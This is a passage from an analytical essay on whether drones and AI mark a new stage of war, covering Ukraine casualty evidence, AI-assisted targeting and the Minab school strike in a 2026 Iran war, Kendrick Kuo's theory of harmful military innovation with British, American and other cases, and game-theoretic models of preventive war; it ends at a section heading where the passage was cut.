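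Russia's casualties relative to the ground it gained also fit Biddle's theory better than they might seem to. Drones alone caused about 178 Russian casualties for each square kilometer that Russia took in 2026. On the Somme in 1916, Britain and France suffered roughly 600,000 casualties to take about 300 square kilometers, or about 2,000 per square kilometer. The comparison is loose because armies were much more densely packed in 1916. But small, scattered groups that hide and advance a little at a time are an extreme version of the dispersion and concealment at the center of Biddle's modern system.

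Salinas and LeVay, the two American officers and scholars who changed their minds about drones, attribute the stalemate to the Russian army's weakness. In 2022 Russian columns drove toward Kyiv ahead of their supplies. Their infantry failed to protect the tanks, and Russian aircraft gave little support. Russia then settled into a static war, which suited drone pilots because nobody forced them to move. A more capable army would attack the pilots, their launch sites and their control stations.

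Salinas and LeVay say they changed their minds because they read military history, not because of the character of the war in Ukraine. Their reversal is therefore a new interpretation of the same evidence. It also explains only half of the stalemate, because Ukraine, which was not fighting with Russian institutions, failed to break through in its own large offensive in the summer of 2023. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that Western analysts, themselves included, may have judged Russia too quickly by Western standards, and that attrition may come to define modern combat.

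Drone defenses are improving as well. Drapatyi says Ukraine now shoots down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation". Gray's expectation that every new weapon provokes an antidote has held so far, but the antidote is incomplete and the attackers keep changing the weapon.

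Several kinds of evidence would help decide the dispute:

- **A battle of movement.** Salinas and LeVay note that two large forces with drones have not yet met before either could dig in. If drones stopped a skilled army with strong air support in such a battle, their explanation would fail and Zagorodnyuk's would gain a great deal.
- **A breakthrough.** If an army used drones to open a gap and then advanced a long way, it would meet Greenwood's standard. If tanks and infantry broke through a dense drone defense by familiar methods, Biddle's theory would look much stronger.
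- **Independent casualty records.** Russian personnel files and hospital records, if historians ever see them, would show whether drones caused half of the casualties or more than four-fifths.
- **Casualties per drone over time.** A steady rise of a few hundredths a year would continue Biddle's trend, whereas a rise of several times within a few years would break it.

### Cheap mass and the small, precise force

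The war in Ukraine has already tested the four predictions that proponents of the revolution in military affairs made in the 1990s.

| Prediction | What happened in Ukraine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small, advanced force does the work of a large one | Both sides keep hundreds of thousands of troops in the war | Mostly wrong |
| Precision replaces mass | Precise weapons cause many or most casualties, but armies use millions of them | Half right |
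| Better sensors remove much of the uncertainty for one side | Both sides can see most movement near the front | Right about visibility, wrong about who benefits |
| Rivals acquire the same weapons | Russia sends up to nearly a thousand long-range drones in a night | Right |

The proponents expected precision to remain expensive. If each guided weapon costs a great deal but rarely misses, a rich country should buy a few and shrink its stockpiles. Western armies largely did so. Once precision became cheap, an army could have both accuracy and numbers, which reversed the argument for small stockpiles. James Rainey, a general who led the US Army's Futures Command, said that he "had to choose between mass and precision" for his whole career and that younger officers would not have to (quoted by Davis).

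Cheap weapons also strain expensive defenses. In September 2025, nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and intercepting them cost far more than the drones themselves. NATO could afford that once, but hundreds of drones a night would exhaust its missile stocks. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for combining small numbers of advanced systems with large numbers of cheap ones.

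Massing soldiers became more dangerous, however. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, argued during the First World War that when every soldier can fire at the enemy, fighting strength grows with the square of an army's size. If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones, his equations predict that the larger side wins with √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,730, soldiers left. That is a strong reason to concentrate forces. But the equations assume that both sides are within range, and drones hit soldiers who are not yet close enough to hit the enemy. Davis concludes that an attacking force must now stay scattered until it has suppressed the drones, gather briefly to take its objective, and then scatter again.

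One version of the small-force prediction has some support. In 2026 Ukraine held off an army with nearly twice as many troops, and drones helped make up for its shortage of infantry. But by an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength, so Ukraine might have held out even without drones. This is weak evidence that technology can replace soldiers, and Ukraine's shortage of infantry remained a serious problem.

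As Krepinevich had expected, neither side kept a technological lead for long, so both needed large reserves of people and equipment to replace their losses.

### AI targeting in the war on Iran

In the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data to help staff find and select targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the war as the first in which the American military reportedly used AI for this at scale. It reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

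Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may describe the same process, in which software proposes a location and a person decides whether to strike it. Either way, the software made the work faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a statement that AI tools can do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

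American and Israeli forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the Iran war, according to the defense analyst John Arquilla in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla 2026). He calculates that this left under three minutes for each target, and notes that the US Air Force eventually aims for 1,000 an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision. He blames the military's obsession with tempo for many of the errors.

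The three-minute figure is misleading because it measures the average interval between strikes, not the time spent on each target. If 50 teams worked at the same time, each could spend nearly two and a half hours on a target, and staff had prepared some targets before the war. The figure for 1,000 an hour is misleading for the same reason. Arquilla's concern is still reasonable, since a faster system needs many more reviewers to give each target the same attention.

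### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, American missiles struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Other estimates range from 150 to 175. Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was known to be using in the war.

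Reporters have traced several failures that led to the strike:

- A preliminary American inquiry found that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data was out of date, according to Just Security.
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes.
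- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, three sources told CNN (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).
- Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

Some headlines claimed more than this evidence supports. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's investigation, which listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so outsiders cannot say how much AI contributed.

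The error probably began with old data that people had failed to correct, which can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed outdated maps. AI may have made such an error more likely by passing old data along quickly and leaving analysts less time to question it. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer similarly said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

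A higher tempo can also produce more errors even if AI makes each decision more accurate. If one target in 400 is wrong, striking 500 targets a day leads to slightly more than one wrong strike a day, and striking 1,000 an hour leads to 60 a day. Arquilla reports that strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals over the following weeks. Those numbers are not enough to determine whether AI raised or lowered the error rate, which would also require a comparable count from an earlier campaign and an explanation of each strike.

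Central Command, which ran the American campaign, responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could work if the software compares old records with recent images and alerts a person when they disagree. It would do little if nobody read the alerts, as apparently happened with the analyst's note.

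### Did AI-aided air power fail?

Arquilla concludes that strategic air power, "even AI-aided, failed yet again". The results since February support much of this. President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority target to keep it from interfering with world trade, but Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil exports. In June, the two governments announced a deal to end the war and reopen the strait. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026) reported in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* that the war had killed thousands and that the deal left the nuclear program to later talks.

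Under the terms signed on June 17, Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called the waiver a major concession from Washington. Arab News' *Iranian officials portray peace deal as strategic victory over US and Israel* (2026) reported that Iranian officials claimed "great victories". Both governments, however, had reasons to present the deal as a success.

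The war had not settled the future of Iran's nuclear program by December. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the war did not destroy the program and that Iran retains nuclear material. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for access to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium, after noticing regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Iran had suspended inspections of bombed sites after Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. Trump defended the 2026 strikes as the only long-term answer, and Vice President Vance blamed the war for the Republican losses in the November elections.

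The war has therefore failed so far to protect shipping or end the nuclear program, but this does not show that AI targeting failed. Maven helped American forces find and strike targets quickly, but the uranium was hard to reach and harder to count without inspectors. The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, which Greenwood cites as an achievement of precision weapons, had left the same problem. Air power had a similar limit in Kosovo in 1999, where Serbia conceded only after 11 weeks of NATO bombing, some 40,000 sorties and the threat of a ground invasion.

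The war also met a condition that Marshall had set for judging the revolution in military affairs, because American forces fought an enemy with many guided weapons of its own. Iran did not match American technology, but it did serious harm by attacking American bases and the infrastructure of American allies in the region with large numbers of cheap drones. Defending against them often required much more expensive missiles, and Ukraine's methods of shooting down drones became useful to the United States. Watts had predicted that bases would become vulnerable and that ships would face greater danger near an enemy's coast.

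The evidence for China's theory of intelligentized war is mixed. The *PLA Daily* commentary that said the war had "validated" military AI was right that AI can greatly speed up the selection of targets. But the war does not show that this speed gives the faster side a decisive advantage, because the United States had the better software and still did not get the settlement it wanted.

Inspectors could settle much of the dispute over the outcome. If they gained access to Isfahan, accounted for the uranium and confirmed that Iran had diluted it, Arquilla's verdict would need revising. If Iran kept the material or built a weapon, the case for failure would be much stronger. Settling the dispute about AI would require the Pentagon's inquiry and Maven's records, which would show how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each, and how often approved targets proved wrong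 compared with targets people found without AI.

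## How belief in a coming stage directs military spending

Armies have to set budgets before historians can judge whether drones and AI have begun a new stage of war. Every budget divides money between current forces and those an army expects to need, and leaders who feel sure of the next stage will more readily cut existing forces to prepare for it. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* (2022) that this can be a serious mistake. Kuo finds that military innovation, which most scholars of the subject treat as an improvement, can also leave a force weaker, most often when a state already has more commitments than it can pay for.

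### Why an army gives up what works

In an earlier version of the article, *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021), Kuo defines an innovation as a new capability, meaning new units and equipment together with a new way of using them. No one has yet fought with the new capability, and its money and people often come from older capabilities that have already worked in war. An innovation therefore helps only if it creates more fighting power than it destroys, and no one can measure either reliably in peacetime.

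A service under moderate pressure, because its tasks are growing or its budget is shrinking, can usually afford to test new ideas slowly and keep its old methods meanwhile. The danger comes when the tasks grow while the budget shrinks, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch". The government could give up some commitments or spend more, but both are unpopular. A new way of fighting seems to close the gap without either. From there the process tends to go wrong in steps:

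1. Officers propose a capability that will replace several older ones, because nothing more modest would close the gap.
2. They interpret thin evidence generously, because they need the proposal to work.
3. They adopt it before they have tested it properly, and treat critics as people stuck in the past.
4. In war the new capability falls short, the enemy exploits the absence of the old ones, and commanders have to relearn them.

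In this account, shortage motivates an army to give up old methods early. A stage theory can justify the decision, because the army loses little if those methods will soon be obsolete.

### Britain's all-tank brigades

Kuo's main case is the British army between the world wars. The army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within two years of the Armistice, while the empire it had to defend had grown to a quarter of the world's land. In 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume there would be no great war for ten years. Almost all the real cuts in defense spending between 1922 and 1926 came from the army.

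Two British officers, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, expected fast tanks, fighting almost alone, to drive around an enemy's flank and wreck its headquarters and supplies, while infantry and artillery followed to occupy the ground. Liddell Hart wrote that the tank would "swallow" the infantryman, the field gunner and the engineer. Fuller thought one mechanized division would be worth at least four ordinary ones in a great war. He also thought tanks could police the empire and break up riots with nonlethal gas.

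The army tested the idea, and the results were poor. In 1927 it set the world's first fully mechanized brigade against an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry. The infantry marched overnight and reached the objective first. In 1928 the same division, reinforced with some tanks, armored cars and extra guns, held a similar mechanized force to a stalemate. In 1934 a larger armored force tried to break through to the enemy's rear, but the defenders blocked its retreat with mines and antitank guns.

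These exercises were inconclusive. The general who directed the 1928 maneuvers said he had planned them to show the armored force's limits, and the experimental units often lacked suitable vehicles. But tank supporters learned almost nothing from them. Liddell Hart said the 1928 results proved that tanks should not mix with unarmored vehicles, and later complained that umpires overrated antitank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander. When war broke out, the British armored division had only one infantry battalion, though four eventually became standard.

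Between the spring of 1941 and June 1942, British forces in the Libyan and Egyptian desert lost most of their battles against German general Erwin Rommel's troops, although they nearly always had more tanks, guns and infantry. The Germans often pulled their tanks back to draw British tanks toward hidden antitank guns. By 1918 the British had learned to deal with such guns by combining infantry, artillery and tanks, as Biddle describes. But the armored divisions usually left their infantry and artillery in the rear, and neither had learned to work with fast tanks. In July 1942 British infantry took their objectives in night attacks, but British tanks and guns had not reached the infantry by dawn, and German tanks destroyed whole brigades.

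The British did better as their commanders brought back the older methods. In October 1942 General Bernard Montgomery opened the Second Battle of El Alamein with a heavy artillery barrage and short infantry advances in the style of 1918. He had predicted that the battle would last 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and his army suffered 13,110 casualties.

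The National Interest's *No End of a Lesson* gives the more traditional explanation that the army's regimental system made it resist reform, which kept it from building on its early experiments. Kuo answers that every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanization and that officers disagreed mainly about its pace. There is good evidence for his view, since the army created all-tank brigades and wrote manuals for them. The two explanations are also compatible, because regiments that trained separately would have found it harder to cooperate whatever their leaders believed about tanks.

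The evidence from the battles is weaker. By the autumn of 1942 Rommel was short of fuel and Montgomery had many more tanks, which would have helped the British whatever their methods. Kuo also begins his test in February 1941, just after Britain had routed a much larger Italian army, and says that Britain's armored division had fought only a few minor skirmishes in that campaign. Yet in the campaign's last days, part of the division raced across the desert and cut off the Italian retreat at Beda Fomm, which is close to what Fuller and Liddell Hart had imagined. The episode suggests that the all-tank theory's failure depended on the quality of the enemy, but it does not vindicate the theory, because the Italians had poor tanks and low morale, and the troops who first blocked the road included infantry and artillery.

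Fuller and Liddell Hart were right that tanks would matter enormously in the next war, and the desert was the open country they had wanted. But they were wrong about how an army should use tanks. A service can therefore predict the next stage correctly, spend accordingly and still do badly.

Germany's army, by contrast, treated the tank as a faster way to carry out the attacks it had developed by 1918. It considered and rejected two radical alternatives, a small professional force that would strike before the enemy mobilized and a guerrilla war against invaders. In 1940, most of its soldiers still moved on foot, by horse or by rail. Kuo concedes that the German case is only an illustration, because his theory predicts when innovation is likely to do harm but not when it will succeed.

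### Preparing for nuclear war

Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds two American cases from the early nuclear age. In 1947 the US Air Force became independent and made atomic bombing its central task. Since 1945, American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, while the United States was taking on the defense of Western Europe. In 1948 the Air Force reduced Tactical Air Command, which prepared fighters to support ground troops, to a small planning headquarters.

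North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American jet fighters based in Japan could stay over the battlefield only briefly, so several squadrons went back to propeller-driven Mustangs from the previous war. Few pilots had practiced attacking enemy troops close to friendly ones. Heavy bombers destroyed most of North Korea's large industrial targets within about three months, but the country drew its supplies from China and the Soviet Union, and the war lasted three years.

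The Air Force's bet on bombers was not clearly a mistake. It built them to fight the Soviet Union, and they may have helped to deter Soviet leaders from joining the war in Korea or starting another in Europe. But the fighting in Korea showed that the Air Force had cut its other skills too far. Kuo compares it with the Navy, which had also wanted an atomic role until the defense secretary cancelled its planned very large carrier in 1949. The Navy instead fought in Korea with carriers from the Second World War and aircraft that could carry heavy bombs and wait over the front for hours, which were more useful there than the carrier it had wanted.

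The US Army's budget and size fell sharply in the 1950s as President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to deter war. From 1956 the Army reorganized its divisions to fight on a battlefield where both sides used atomic weapons. Each "Pentomic" division had five battle groups of about 1,400 soldiers, spread widely so that one bomb could destroy only one of them. The others would then gather quickly and counterattack. Maxwell Taylor, the general who introduced the design, later acknowledged that putting nuclear weapons in the division also helped the Army claim a share of the nuclear arsenal.

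The design had practical problems. One general had to direct five battle groups along with artillery, tanks and engineers, and the groups had too few radios and armored carriers to scatter and regroup as quickly as the plan required. The division also had less artillery for a non-nuclear war. In the early 1960s the Army replaced the design with a more conventional one, in which three brigade headquarters controlled whatever mix of battalions a task needed.

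Greenwood reports Kuo's conclusion that the British army, the Air Force and the Pentomic Army each gave up skills they needed in the next war. The Pentomic case fits this least well, because the U.S. Army had finished replacing those divisions by 1964, a year before it sent large ground units to fight in Vietnam. The Pentomic design still caused several years of disruption, and considerable danger during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Pentomic divisions were defending West Germany. The U.S. Army discovered its error from exercises, which the British army had failed to do.

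### Information in place of armor

The US Army invested in the revolution in military affairs through Future Combat Systems, which RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* describes as the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned. It began in October 1999, when General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, set out to make the Army easier to move. He wanted to be able to send a brigade anywhere in four days, a division in five and five divisions in 30, which was impossible with heavy tanks.

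The Army therefore planned eight kinds of light armored vehicle, along with drones, ground robots and sensors, all on one wireless network. They would replace the Abrams tank, the Bradley infantry vehicle and the Paladin self-propelled gun. Crews would survive because the network would show them the enemy first, so they could shoot from a distance or avoid the fight. The Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System* reports that the designers wanted vehicles light enough to fly in a C-130, a transport aircraft that can use small airfields.

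The invasion of Iraq had already exposed a weakness in this plan. In April 2003, American sensors gave a battalion almost no warning before several thousand Iraqi soldiers attacked it at a bridge southwest of Baghdad. The battalion held the bridge largely because it had heavy tanks. Roadside bombs were an even harder problem, since a sensor that can find a tank from the air will usually miss an artillery shell under a road.

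On April 6, 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the vehicles, which accounted for $87 billion, more than half of the program's planned cost. The following week he said the design assumed that "lower weight, greater fuel efficiency and, above all, near-total situational awareness" would make up for thinner armor, as quoted in Government Executive's *Defense chief to tap Army modernization funds for new vehicle program* (2009). He said in a speech, reported in the U.S. Army's *Gates address focuses on family, future, funding*, that the vehicles' designers were still using assumptions from nine years earlier. The Pentagon formally ended the whole program that June. The Army had spent about $20 billion by the Lexington Institute's count, and some other estimates are slightly lower.

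The Army had replied that the program was useful in every kind of war, and that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had used several of its technologies successfully, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Gates partly agreed, and kept many of the drones and sensors for the existing brigades. The information systems therefore had some value, but it was a mistake to treat them as a substitute for armor.

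Kuo's theory explains the program's start better than its survival. In the 1990s the Army lost more than a third of its soldiers while taking on peacekeeping in Bosnia and Kosovo, a fair example of growing tasks and shrinking resources. But its budget rose steeply after 2001, and the program continued for eight more years. Part of the reason may be how Shinseki set it up. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* explains that he gave the early work to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly because he reportedly expected strong opposition from generals who preferred heavy vehicles. Kuo values such opponents because they force supporters of a new idea to answer the obvious objections.

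Future Combat Systems did less harm in battle than the all-tank brigades, because the Army still had its Abrams tanks and Bradleys when the program failed. But the Army lost money and about ten years. It planned to field a successor, the Ground Combat Vehicle, by 2017 but cancelled it in 2014, and it still relies on updated versions of vehicles it first fielded in the 1980s.

### Bets that paid

Precision munitions are the clearest American success. Between 1965 and 1968 American aircraft flew hundreds of missions against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam and failed to bring it down. In May 1972 a small group of fighters brought it down in one raid, mostly with laser-guided bombs. The Pentagon kept investing in precision munitions for two decades, and in the 1991 Gulf War guided bombs destroyed bridges, aircraft shelters and tanks with one or two attempts each. Greenwood notes that American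 forces used about as many laser-guided weapons in a 1972 bombing campaign as in 1991, but that the later ones were far more effective.

Unlike Future Combat Systems, guided bombs had worked in combat before the Pentagon put large sums into them, and they required the Air Force to give up very little. A laser seeker and steering fins fit onto an ordinary bomb, and existing aircraft could carry it. Most of the bombs American aircraft dropped on Iraq in 1991 were still unguided, so if guidance had failed in the desert dust, the Air Force could have fought much as it had before.

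The advantage did not last, because China adopted similar technologies, as *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes. But by then the investment had helped the United States in several wars.

In other famous successes, the military also kept its old capability. Germany's armored divisions were a small part of its army, and the US Navy was still building battleships while it learned to use carriers. One exception was Admiral John Fisher, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1904. He scrapped about 150 older ships to free crews and money for modern ones, and Britain kept control of the sea's surface in the First World War. But he may have scrapped too many, since the navy was later short of small ships to protect merchant vessels from submarines.

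| Predicted stage | The bet | Next war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tanks decide battles almost alone | British tank brigades with little infantry or artillery | Desert War, 1941–42 | Repeated defeats until older methods returned |
| Atomic bombing decides major wars | US Air Force bombers, at the expense of support for troops | Korea, 1950–53 | Hurried return to older aircraft and skills, though the bombers may have deterred a larger war |
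| Armies fight on an atomic battlefield | Five scattered battle groups in each US Army division | Vietnam, after the Army had dropped the design | Years of disruption and no test in combat |
| Better information replaces armor | Future Combat Systems | Iraq and Afghanistan, during development | Cancelled after about $20 billion |
| Guided weapons replace masses of unguided ones | American laser-guided bombs and sensors, alongside older weapons | Gulf War, 1991 | Large gains in accuracy, which rivals later copied |

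### Why the cases give no success rate

Four of the five bets in the table went badly, at least in part, but this does not mean that such bets fail 80 percent of the time, because writers choose famous cases in which something dramatic happened. Suppose that armies made 100 large bets on a predicted stage and 60 succeeded. If historians made one in ten of the successes famous and half of the failures, a list of famous cases would contain 6 successes and 20 failures, suggesting a success rate of 23 percent instead of 60 percent.

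The choice of cases can also make innovation look better than it is. Kuo notes that the political scientist Stephen Rosen searched American military history for clear cases of harmful innovation and reported finding none. Rosen thought American mistakes all came from failing to innovate. Kuo later found American cases in the Air Force and the Army. Much of their disagreement comes from how they define harmful innovation. A reviewer of the field whom Kuo quotes found that researchers mostly studied reforms that had improved performance, which made innovation look reliably good.

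A fair estimate would require a list of every major reorganization or weapons program that militaries justified by a prediction about future war, including those historians have forgotten, and a definition of success chosen before looking at the results. Even then, the Air Force's bombers would be hard to classify, because they were useless for much of the fighting in Korea but might have been decisive in a war that never happened.

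The cases are more useful for showing how bets on a coming stage go wrong. In the desert, Korea and the Army's vehicle program, the trouble came from treating an unproven capability as a replacement for existing ones. This pattern also comes from a few chosen cases, but the reason for it does not depend on their number, because an army that has kept its old skills loses less when a forecast proves wrong.

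### Full conversion or a hedge

Suppose an army can convert completely to a predicted form of war, hedge by building a few experimental units and keeping most of its existing force, or change nothing. The table uses invented numbers for the value of each result to the army, and *p* is the chance that the predicted stage arrives.

| Choice | Stage arrives | Stage does not arrive | Average result |
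|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversion | +10 | −8 | 18*p* − 8 |
| Hedge | +4 | −1 | 5*p* − 1 |
| No change | −6 | 0 | −6*p* |

Full conversion beats the hedge only when 18*p* − 8 is greater than 5*p* − 1, or when *p* exceeds 7/13, about 54 percent. The hedge beats doing nothing once *p* exceeds 1/11, about 9 percent, so hedging is the best choice between those two figures. The crude base rates from Krepinevich's list of military revolutions, 19 and 32 percent over 15 years, both fall well inside that range. Choosing full conversion therefore requires specific evidence that this revolution is much more likely than the historical average.

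As happened with Britain's tanks, a stage can arrive in a form the army has not prepared for. Let *q* be the chance that the army has chosen the right method, given that the stage arrives, and suppose that full conversion with the wrong method also loses 8. The average result of conversion becomes 18*pq* − 8. If *q* is three in four, conversion beats the hedge only when the stage is more than 82 percent likely. If *q* is below two in three, the hedge does better even when the stage is certain to come. This calculation favors the hedge because it ignores the chance that experimental units also choose the wrong method, though they can change it at much lower cost than a whole army can.

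### What waiting costs

Waiting has risks too, and much of the pressure to spend early comes from people who worry about them. In *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024), a review of Krepinevich's 2023 book on disruptive innovation, the historian Richard Overy describes catching up with rivals as a central part of military affairs for thousands of years. A Hoover Institution study urges Congress to make the Pentagon move faster. An opinion article in Breaking Defense argues that the services too easily reject new concepts as unproven, even though nobody can prove a new way of fighting in peacetime.

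That last argument is a good one, because a demand for proof will always favor the weapons an army already has, but it does not justify ignoring evidence against a new concept. The British army had such evidence from three discouraging exercises, plausible warnings about antitank guns, and the First World War, when its own tanks broke down and burned.

The calculation can also account for the danger of waiting. If a rival that converted first could win a quick war, leaving a hedged army at −2 instead of +4 when the stage arrived, the break-even point for full conversion would fall from 54 percent to about 37. That is still above both base rates, but better evidence that a particular revolution is under way could justify conversion.

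How much a late start harms an army depends mainly on how quickly it can catch up. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues that militaries copy or counter new technology so fast that the first user's advantage soon disappears, as The Signal (2025) reports. The spread of drones to both sides in Ukraine supports this. But Ukraine and Russia had years to copy each other, while France collapsed in 1940 after six weeks. Hedging is much safer for an army that has room to retreat, time to retrain and factories that can expand quickly. An army that holds a small territory next to a strong enemy may have to commit earlier, which makes choosing the right method more important.

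A hedge can also be too small to teach anything. Britain's experimental brigade lacked the right vehicles, so both sides could dismiss its results. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* describes a related problem in the United States, where years of fighting insurgents kept the services from testing new weapons under conditions realistic for a major war. The article warns against building highly specialized forces around one picture of that war. Useful experiments need complete units with enough equipment, and opponents who are free to win.

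The US Marine Corps came closer to full conversion in 2020, when it decided to give up all its tanks and most of its cannon artillery to pay for missiles and drones suited to a war with China in the western Pacific. No war has yet tested the decision, and a land campaign elsewhere could make it look like the British army's mistake. But the US Army kept its tanks, so the country is still hedged. A service can take a larger risk when another service has kept the skills it is giving up, provided the two have practiced fighting together.

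## How belief in a coming stage affects the risks states take

An army that prepares for the wrong stage of war may lose battles it could have won. Belief in a coming stage can also affect whether a government goes to war. Leaders who expect a rival to enter the next stage first and gain a lasting advantage may prefer a war now to a weaker position later.

### War as a commitment problem

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. States may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that misjudgment cannot be the whole explanation, because some wars continue long after both sides know each other well. He argues that states may also fight when they can see a settlement both prefer, because nobody can force either of them to keep to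 it later.

Suppose states A and B share a prize worth 1 a year for five years, such as the revenue of a disputed province. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would bear a one-time cost of 0.2. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting today is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 = 2.8 to A.

Now suppose A believes that B is about to master a new form of war, and that A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 next year. B can give A the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year, a war would be worth only 0.2 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.6 to A, and B would have no reason to concede more than that. The best peaceful offer A can believe is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so A attacks. B may sincerely promise more, but as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know that the promise will be worthless once B is dominant.

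If A instead expects its chance of winning to fall only to 0.55, a war next year would be worth 2.0, the best offer rises to 3.0, and peace holds. The armies, the costs and today's odds are the same in both cases, and only A's belief differs.

These offers assume that B sets the terms each year and A can only accept them or fight. Powell's general formula gives the most that B could credibly promise, which is everything except what B could get by fighting. With that formula, the offers are larger but the outcomes are the same.

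| What A expects | Value of war now | Best offer if B sets the terms | Most B can credibly promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 0.2 next year | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | War |
| Chance falls to 0.55 next year | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Peace |
| Chance falls by 0.1 a year, reaching 0.2 in the fifth year | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | Peace, though only just if B sets the terms |

As the last row shows, a slow decline leaves B time to compensate A along the way, so a stage that arrives gradually is much less dangerous than one that arrives all at once.

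A doesn't have to be certain of the sudden fall to 0.2, either. Let *r* be the probability A assigns to it, with 0.55 as the alternative. If B sets the terms, peace is worth 3.0 − 1.4*r* to A, which is less than 2.8 once *r* exceeds about 14 percent. With the largest credible promises, the threshold rises to about 43 percent.

Higher expected losses from fighting, by contrast, make war less likely. If each side expected to lose more than 0.6 instead of 0.2, B could credibly promise enough to keep the peace even if A expected the sudden fall. A belief about future warfare can therefore make war more likely if it leads a state to expect a worse future or small losses from fighting, and less likely if it leads the state to expect terrible losses.

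Powell shows that a large advantage for whoever attacks first creates a similar problem. If two states are dividing a prize worth 5, and either would win with probability 0.6 by striking first, each could expect 2.8 from a surprise attack. Those expected gains add up to 5.6, more than the prize is worth, so no division of it can remove both states' temptation to attack.

### The cult of the offensive in 1914

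The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) that European soldiers and politicians helped cause the war by greatly exaggerating the power of attack, even though machine guns and trenches favored defenders. In his account, they therefore thought conquest could be quick, the first army to mobilize would gain a great deal, and a state whose relative strength declined would be in mortal danger.

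Germany's war plan in 1914 called for defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize its larger army. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, which threatened this timetable, and Germany declared war on Russia two days later.

German leaders also feared the future strength of Russia, which was expanding its army and railways in a program due for completion around 1917. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged a preventive war because he expected Russia to be too strong within two or three years.

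Critics dispute the idea that a mistaken theory of war produced the offensive plans. Scott Sagan argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that alliances required them. France, for example, needed Russia to attack Germany early, and an army that could only defend its own border would have been little use to an ally. Keir Lieber (2007) argued from German military records that the planners expected a long and costly war. If he is right, belief in easy conquest cannot explain their choice to attack.

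These criticisms apply less to the fear of Russian growth, but that fear rested on a forecast about soldiers, guns and railway lines, not about a new stage of war. So 1914 is good evidence that leaders who expect to decline take greater risks, and weaker evidence that theories of future warfare lead them to do so. A more accurate theory might even have made leaders more cautious. In 1898 the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch predicted that modern firepower would force armies into trenches and ruin the countries that fought. Leaders who believed him would have expected war to do them much more harm.

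### Britain's fear of the bomber

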